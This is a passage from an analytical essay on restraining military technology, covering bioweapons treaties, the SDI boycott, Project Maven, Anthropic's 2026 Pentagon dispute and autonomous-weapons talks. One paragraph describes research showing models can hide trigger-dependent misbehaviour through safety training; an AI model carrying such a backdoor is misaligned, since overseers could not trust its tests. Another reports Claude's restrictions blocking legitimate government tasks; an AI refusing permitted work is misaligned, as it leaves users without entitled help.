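Nixon had promised that US intelligence agencies would keep watch, so the country would not be "vulnerable to surprise" by a cheat. The agencies suspected Sverdlovsk but missed the size of Biopreparat for about fifteen years. Yet nobody has shown that the Soviet Union gained anything from its secret weapons during that time. It never used them against the United States, and the only people the programme is known to have killed in large numbers were Soviet citizens. Nor could the Soviet Union use the weapons to frighten the United States into concessions while it kept them secret.

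The nuclear deterrent explains most of this. In the earlier example of two rivals deciding whether to halt, a state had to be more than 60% confident that the other would halt too. That assumed halting alone (L = 0) was much worse than a race (R = 3). If nuclear weapons deter a germ attack equally well whether or not a state has germ weapons of its own, halting alone is hardly worse than a race, and raising L to 2.9 lowers the threshold to about 5%. Halting could therefore make sense for Nixon even if the Soviets were very unlikely to do the same.

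Nixon still took a risk. If there had been a war, American doctors might have faced plague or anthrax that their drugs could not treat. A larger offensive programme might have alerted the Americans to what genetic engineering could do, although defensive researchers could have studied that under the exception in Nixon's order. American biological weapons would not have helped doctors treat patients, and there is little reason to think they would have deterred the Soviets, who had built up their own programme for decades while the Americans had one.

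American restraint did not persuade Moscow to stop, and it did not prevent Iraq and South Africa from starting programmes in the 1980s. Still, Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for two decades, points out in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons never became as widespread as many feared, and he credits the convention with a major part in that. This is hard to prove, since the weapons' own drawbacks may have deterred governments.

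A government considering a halt to military AI would want to know what could play the part of the nuclear deterrent. Nuclear weapons might deter a rival from using better drone autopilots in an all-out attack. They would be less reassuring if the rival's AI could find the submarines that carry them, or if, as Shulman and Armstrong feared, a short lead let one state disarm the others. In that case L would be far below R, and halting unilaterally would be much more dangerous than it was in 1969.

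### The failed protocol and the proposal to use AI

Members of the convention spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to add a way of checking compliance, which the treaty lacked. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, a new organisation would have sent teams to visit some of them, and a member could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The New York Times published its report on the bomblet and the germ factory six weeks later.

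Mahley had a point about detection, because Biopreparat's sites made real vaccines and a team on a short, announced visit might well have seen only vaccine production. Visits can still be useful without proving guilt. A government that expects visitors has to spend money and effort hiding a weapons programme, and more people have to know the secret. The American objection about biodefence also shows that a country can stop building a weapon and still refuse to let others confirm it.

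Talks on verification then stagnated for two decades. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). The administration never gave details of the system. Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, reviewed the follow-up in *A very thin gruel, indeed*, published by The Trench. At a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, American officials listed uses for AI such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping governments fill in forms. The senior official mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI.

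AI could help with verification by searching publications, purchases and other open information for hints of a secret programme, as Fluegel suggests, or by comparing what states declare about themselves. It might detect, for example, that the scientists at a supposedly civilian institute had all stopped publishing. But the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cautions that such a system cannot create a verification regime that states have not agreed to. AI also could not determine what a flask of anthrax is for. Meselson's team needed gravestones, interviews and permission to enter the city, and still could not say what Compound 19 had been doing.

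The members have been working on a broader package since 2022, including a body to advise on new science and another to help poorer countries. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block it. By the end of August 2026 they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events. The remaining disputes included sanctions, who may donate money, and the role of consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures. Agreement on most of the text has little effect by itself, because members don't have to honour any of it until they all accept the whole package.

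The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned delegates by video that AI was making biological weapons easier to develop and that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). On verification, the draft package before them would only set up another working group to discuss possible measures and whether they should be binding.

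## When researchers and companies refuse military work

DARPA and the rest of the Pentagon depend on outside researchers and companies, who are free to turn down military work. Hans Bethe refused to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, but this did not stop its development. Since then, large groups of researchers and whole companies have also refused military work. Each time, the Pentagon found other people to do it, and in 2026 it also punished a company that had refused.

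### The boycott of missile-defence money

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. By May 1986 about 3,700 professors and senior researchers and 2,800 graduate students and junior researchers had signed it. The signers included 15 Nobel laureates and 57% of the combined faculty of the country's top 20 physics departments.

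The signers argued that no defence could reliably protect the population against a Soviet attack, and that a partial one would speed up the arms race. They also thought that professors who took SDI money would lend their university's name to the programme just as Congress was deciding whether to fund it. James Ionson, who ran SDI's university research, had also said openly that a named researcher at MIT gave him something real to sell to Congress.

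The boycott did little to reduce the supply of labour. Ionson's office reported well over 2,000 applications from academics, and most SDI money went to defence contractors and government laboratories. If universities did 5% of the work, for example, losing half of it without replacement would have cut total effort by only 2.5%. Meanwhile, SDI's budget grew from about $1.4 billion in fiscal 1985 to about $3.6 billion in 1988.

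The scientists' pledge not to work on SDI may have done more to damage the programme's reputation than to slow its research. Congress gave the programme roughly three-quarters of what Reagan requested for 1986 and two-thirds for 1987. The federal deficit and Democratic opposition would explain much of that even without the pledge, but members who wanted to cut the request could cite opposition from most of the country's leading physicists. The resignation of David Parnas, a computer scientist and long-standing Navy consultant, probably did as much as several hundred signatures. In 1985 he left an SDI advisory panel that paid him $1,000 a day, and published his reasons for thinking that nobody could ever trust the software. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the organisation and turned it towards shorter-range missiles, but research on missile defence continued.

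### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Software would find and label objects in the footage, initially in 38 categories such as vehicles and people, and an analyst would decide what to do about them. The military was using the software in the Middle East by the end of the year. Google joined as a subcontractor and helped build the image recognition.

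Google's staff found out about the company's work on Maven, and in spring 2018 more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive that began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". The number of signatures later reached about 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. The protesters thought this distinction meant little, since the military could use the same labels to choose whom to strike. Robert Work, who had set up Maven as Deputy Secretary of Defense, complained that they were ignoring the soldiers and civilians whom better analysis might save.

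In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. Google could easily afford to lose the contract, which executives had put at $9 million in a year when its parent company took in about $137 billion. Internal emails showed, however, that some managers had hoped for much more.

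Work on Maven hardly paused. Palantir, a data-analysis company founded with military and intelligence customers in mind, played a central part, and Amazon and Microsoft were also suppliers. Maven now combines drone video with satellite images and other intelligence, and helps staff choose targets. American forces used it to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024. In one series of Army exercises, about 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken some 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users, and the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million to about $1.3 billion. NATO has also bought its own version.

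Other companies took over all of Google's share of the work, perhaps after a short delay, so r in the earlier formula was at least 1. The protest did change Google's behaviour for a while. That October, the company dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles.

In February 2025 Google deleted the promise about weapons and surveillance. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. By then Google's staff had less power to object. The company had fired about 50 people the previous spring after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government. Rivals had also loosened their restrictions on military use. OpenAI dropped its general ban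 in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November.

The Google protesters were probably not typical of people in AI. In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% strongly opposed work on military surveillance, and only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Around the same time, a team at Georgetown University surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry. Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI, and they preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones. Both surveys predate the war in Ukraine and today's chatbots, and the first had a response rate of under a fifth. But they suggest that many researchers objected to particular uses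 of AI and not to having the armed forces as a customer, which is roughly the position Anthropic took six years later.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic was an enthusiastic military supplier. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, at first through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon. Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

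Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's staff portal, officials asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

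Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for refusing to let Claude be used in autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to run a lethal weapon by itself, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he was worried that existing law was not written to address what AI could do. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a profile of nearly anyone. DARPA had wanted something similar from Total Information Awareness, but the software to do it did not yet exist.

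The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide, rather than about any planned operation. The Pentagon could have accepted a ban on things it said it would not do, and Anthropic could have relied on the law to forbid them, but neither trusted the other with future cases.

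According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Michael also said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Commanders could reasonably dislike that arrangement, even if they never had to call.

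### From ultimatum to exclusion

On 9 January 2026, the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

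Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government then took several measures in less than a week:

| Date | Measure | Legal basis | Result in court |
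|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products | No statute named | District court bars agencies from carrying it out |
| 27 February | Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with Anthropic | None that the court could find | District court rules it unlawful |
| 3 March | Hegseth excludes Anthropic from national security systems as a supply chain risk | Section 3252 of Title 10, from a 2010 law | District court sets it aside |
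| 3 March | Hegseth excludes Anthropic from the Pentagon's information technology more broadly | Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 law | Appeals court upholds it, 2–1 |

As written, Hegseth's post was the most severe, because companies such as Amazon sell to the military and also do a lot of business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later retreated from it, telling the district court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The lawyers said contractors could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

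The designation had already worried customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", while its Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Most of the threatened loss would therefore come from the government scaring away other customers.

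The government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Congress passed the 2010 law out of concern about attacks on military networks, and the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

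Much of the legal argument depended on whether Anthropic was technically able to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael's memorandum warned that the company might do so. If it could, a dispute over contract terms would be a real security problem.

Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see what military users type, alter the Claude model they are using, or shut it down. The company hands over a finished model, which then runs on systems it cannot enter. The two limits were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It can change what Claude does only by training a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it.

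The government then shifted its argument to those new versions, claiming that Anthropic could secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into one of them. This argument is stronger than the first. Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model can learn to behave well in tests and badly when a particular trigger appears, and that standard safety training may fail to remove this behaviour. A model could therefore pass the Pentagon's tests and still contain such hidden training. But this is true of every frontier model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's was no riskier as a technology than any other "black box". The remaining question was whether officials could trust Anthropic more than its rivals.

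Anthropic had at least been open about its limits, whereas a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract. But Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of values, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The example in the district court's record was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

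### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress sent challenges under the 2018 law straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Its other claims went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who suspended the measures before her on 26 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the measure before it, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military supplies during a war.

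Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, which requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The government's own conduct counted heavily against it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon could stop buying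 Claude whenever it liked.

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use, and it does not mention an adversary. Bot Mutiny quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not reach a model already in use, but this did not help its case, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would train them.

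Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, not an open refusal to sell on certain terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

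The two rulings can both stand on the definition, because the laws are worded differently and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin on the narrower one. They conflict more directly over motive. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it contracts, and that officials acted only after it refused their terms. Lin noted that they acted the day after Amodei published his criticism. Both accounts are accurate, but Amodei refused the terms and criticised them in the same public statement, so the timing cannot show which provoked the government. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" as well as its terms, which partly supports Lin. The majority's best evidence is that the talks had continued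 after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons.

### What OpenAI and others accepted

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The weapons clause applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI argued that its safeguards were stronger than a usage policy because its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared engineers involved. Amodei told his staff the arrangement was "safety theater". After criticism from users and employees, Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI negotiated stronger wording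 on surveillance a few days later.

Judging by OpenAI's public account, its position was closer to Anthropic's than their leaders' language suggested. Both companies wanted to prevent the same two uses of AI, but OpenAI mostly tied its limits to existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to the lawful-use standard for classified work before the deadline. Google's Gemini was already on the staff portal, and since Hegseth's order covered all AI contracts, Google presumably accepted similar terms. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

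Some of their employees disagreed. Staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and others also filed in support. The scientists who objected to SDI in 1986 could refuse the money themselves, but if an OpenAI engineer resigned in 2026, the model would still exist and the loss of one engineer would make little difference to the Pentagon.

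A joint refusal by all the leading companies would have been much more powerful than Anthropic's alone, but it is hard to arrange. A firm that abandons the refusal wins the contract, so companies face the same prisoner's dilemma shown in the earlier tables. Firms that agree on which customers to refuse may also breach competition law. Legislation would avoid both problems by binding every supplier, and the Pentagon too. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced a bill to set legal limits on autonomous killing, domestic surveillance and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. It needed votes from Republicans, who controlled the Senate.

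### The government's levers

A government can put pressure on an AI company through what it buys. The mildest way is through contract wording, and the Pentagon tried to make "any lawful use" a standard term across the industry. It could use the same power to encourage restraint, by buying only from companies that pass certain safety tests or keep certain limits in their products, but Hegseth's order used that power against such limits.

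The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is more coercive. It lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers'. The Trump administration used it in 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators. It is uncertain whether the act could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits. Under the regulations, a company may turn down an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a different product. That argument would have been stronger if the order had required retraining the model. The government could have answered that it wanted the same software under a contract with one sentence removed. No court had to decide, because Hegseth never carried out the threat.

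A president has used the Defense Production Act to monitor AI development once. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the law's information-gathering powers to make companies report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. The order did not require companies to stop anything, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Excluding a company as a supplier can do the most damage and would seem the most likely to slow it down, since lost revenue leaves less money for research. Hegseth did not want that either. He ordered Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement, and Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. The threats to compel Anthropic and to expel it also contradicted each other, as Lin observed, because one implied that the company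 was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it. Both make sense as ways to get Claude on the Pentagon's terms, or to show other suppliers what happens if they refuse.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic check whether Claude could reveal nuclear weapons secrets, sent the company stop-work orders. If the orders covered that project, safety research was one of the few things the government halted. Nobody in the dispute tried to slow the development of frontier models. Anthropic released more powerful versions of Claude during the litigation, and the government wanted to use them.

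A government that wanted to restrain AI could still use these powers. A company that fears losing billions in revenue would probably also listen to a demand for a pause. But the government's legal authority is weaker than its threats suggest. The supply chain laws let an agency, as a customer, refuse a product for its own systems, but neither law lets the Pentagon forbid a company to train its next model.

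### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon originally gave itself 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Claude. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of the classified AI work that had used Anthropic's models had moved elsewhere by about 10 September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected to finish in October and were already introducing frontier models tuned for military use. Replacing Claude on classified networks thus took the Pentagon about seven months, longer than it had planned. Anthropic's refusal caused a delay for those users and perhaps left them with somewhat worse models, but there is no public evidence that it prevented any particular use of AI.

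On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal against Lin's first order had been on hold while the Washington case went ahead.

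The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force at the Pentagon, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors' civilian customers. By 5 December Anthropic was advising the government about the cryptographic weaknesses it had found. A supplier thinking of refusing the Pentagon can see that Anthropic survived, but Anthropic had a great deal of commercial revenue and a large legal team. A smaller firm that sells mainly to the armed forces has neither, and under the D.C. Circuit's reading it could lose nearly all its customers for insisting on a contract clause.

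## The talks on limiting autonomous weapons

Anthropic tried to keep its model out of autonomous weapons with a contract clause, but the clause bound only one customer. Since 2014 governments have been discussing whether to limit the weapons by treaty, which would bind the army of every country that joined, whoever supplied its software. This is the longest-running attempt to restrain military AI by agreement. In November 2026 governments agreed to continue the talks for two more years.

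### Where autonomy begins

The UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, but this definition becomes unclear when applied to real weapons.

In one version of a small anti-tank drone, a pilot sees a tank on camera and marks it, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres in case the enemy jams the radio link. In another, an operator draws a box on a map and sends the drone to attack any tank it finds there. The maker could also have this second drone show the operator each tank and wait ten seconds for a veto. The Pentagon classes the first version as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. It classes the second as autonomous, even with the veto, because the drone can attack without further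 human action. A government that treats supervision as the deciding factor could exclude the version with the veto from its definition of autonomous weapons, though a critic could answer that ten seconds is hardly enough to check a blurry picture.

China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018. A weapon would count only if, among other things, humans had no control over it at any point in its mission, nobody could stop it once it had started, and it could learn to do things its makers did not expect. None of the drones above would qualify if the operator could call them back. China could therefore support a ban without giving up any weapon it was likely to want.

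In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The definition was easier to agree on because no treaty yet banned the weapons it covers. A ban would give each government a reason to argue that its own systems fall outside the definition.

### Consensus in Geneva

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. It is a general agreement to which members add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol. The members who objected in these talks were the United States and Russia.

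An expert group has met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2017. In 2023 the convention's members told the group to draw up "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding, and to report to the November 2026 review conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. JURIST reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them.

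Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces changes to the wording through the rest of the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of his account comes from conversations in the corridors. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the seven countries' proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and delegates had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday, supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a protocol and accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still committed members to "negotiate, by consensus,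 an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. Under the final text, the expert group is to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that there was no "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The new mandate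 does go slightly further than the 2023 one, because the group now has to write an instrument and not just its elements. But Russia and the United States can still veto the result, or agree to it only as a set of recommendations.

### Votes in New York

No country can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly, which has passed one on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The disarmament committee votes first each time, followed by the full Assembly. Each result below gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions.

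| Year | Committee | Full Assembly | Against in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Six states, including Israel, Russia and the United States |

The resolution the committee voted on in 2023 was the first to deal with these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to every state, including the 65 or so UN members outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists China, India, Iran, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine among those that abstained that year. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", in the words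 of Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support in 2026 was about the same, at 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

A government gives up very little by voting for more talks. About 160 states have voted for these resolutions, but only 98 were willing to consider binding rules. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and then changed sides under the Trump administration. In December 2025 it also opposed a more general resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The other four opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations.

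The Assembly could use its majority to start treaty negotiations, as it did with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A group of willing states could also negotiate without the UN. Supporters did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for cluster bombs in 2008, after the need for consensus had prevented strong bans in the CCW. More than 160 countries joined the mine treaty, and the trade in mines almost ended. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in either way would come sooner and could be stronger, but it would mostly bind countries that aren't building the weapons.

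### Banning some and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty do not want to ban every autonomous weapon. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades, and few people object to a machine shooting down a missile over open sea. Under the usual two-tier proposal, states would ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and regulate the others. In 2021 the ICRC also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people. For the rest, it recommended limits on what they may target, how long and over how wide an area they may operate, and their use where civilians are present. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

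The United States and Russia reply that the laws of war already cover all this. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. In 2023 the United States, Australia, Britain, Japan and three other allies proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons based on those existing duties. On this view the first tier adds nothing, because a weapon that cannot be used lawfully is already illegal. The United States wants to keep the second tier, which contains the new limits, voluntary.

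Suppose the operator of the drone with the box checks the area, sees three tanks and no civilians, and launches. If the drone attacks within two minutes, the operator's judgement is probably still good. If it circles for six hours, a family may have taken shelter beside one of the tanks. Existing law requires the commander to have acted reasonably but sets no limit in minutes or square kilometres. A treaty could set such limits, or at least oblige each state to set them for every weapon. Armies would lose some flexibility, since a sensible limit for a town would be far too strict for the middle of the ocean. This is a fair objection to using one number everywhere, but it does not justify having no rule.

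American officials have also argued that autonomy may save civilians, because a machine can aim more precisely than a frightened soldier and doesn't act out of revenge. This may be true of some systems, which is a reason to test them and keep the ones that save civilians. The two-tier proposal allows this unless a weapon targets people.

Russia also argues that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and must do so by consensus, which protects its veto. India opposed the first Assembly resolution partly because it did not want a second forum competing with the CCW, and it has called a binding treaty premature. It also worries about rules that stigmatise a dual-use technology before poorer countries have benefited from it. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States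 among the opponents in November, and all three are developing such weapons.

### The ban on blinding lasers

The same convention, under the same consensus rule, once banned a weapon before armies had widely fielded it. Sweden raised the problem of lasers that blind soldiers in 1986. The ICRC then held meetings with eye doctors, laser specialists and military officers, and Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes. By 1995, a Chinese state company was offering a portable laser for sale, and its brochure mentioned injuring enemy soldiers' eyes. The Pentagon had resisted a ban, but in September 1995 the Defense Secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. That October, CCW members agreed to ban such lasers in Protocol IV, which took effect in 1998. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser around the same time.

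Protocol IV bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the unaided eye. It doesn't ban developing or making them, and it doesn't provide for inspections. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and attack optical equipment, even if someone is blinded by accident.

This is one of the better counterexamples to Greenwood's claim that no agreement has stopped a technical change the United States wanted. The Army had funded and tested its laser. Greenwood could reply that the laser was officially meant for attacking enemy sights, which the protocol still allows, and that Perry had changed American policy before the agreement. The second reply again comes close to making his claim true by definition.

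Armies found the laser ban easy to accept, partly because they could already kill the soldiers they would have blinded. In the earlier formula, a state without blinding lasers was hardly worse off if only its rival had them (L) than if both did (R), so it needed almost no trust to agree to a ban. Officers also had a selfish reason to agree, because a cheap blinding weapon in the hands of guerrillas or terrorists would threaten their own pilots. None of this holds for autonomous weapons. A country whose drones need a radio link may lose to one whose drones do not, so L is well below R.

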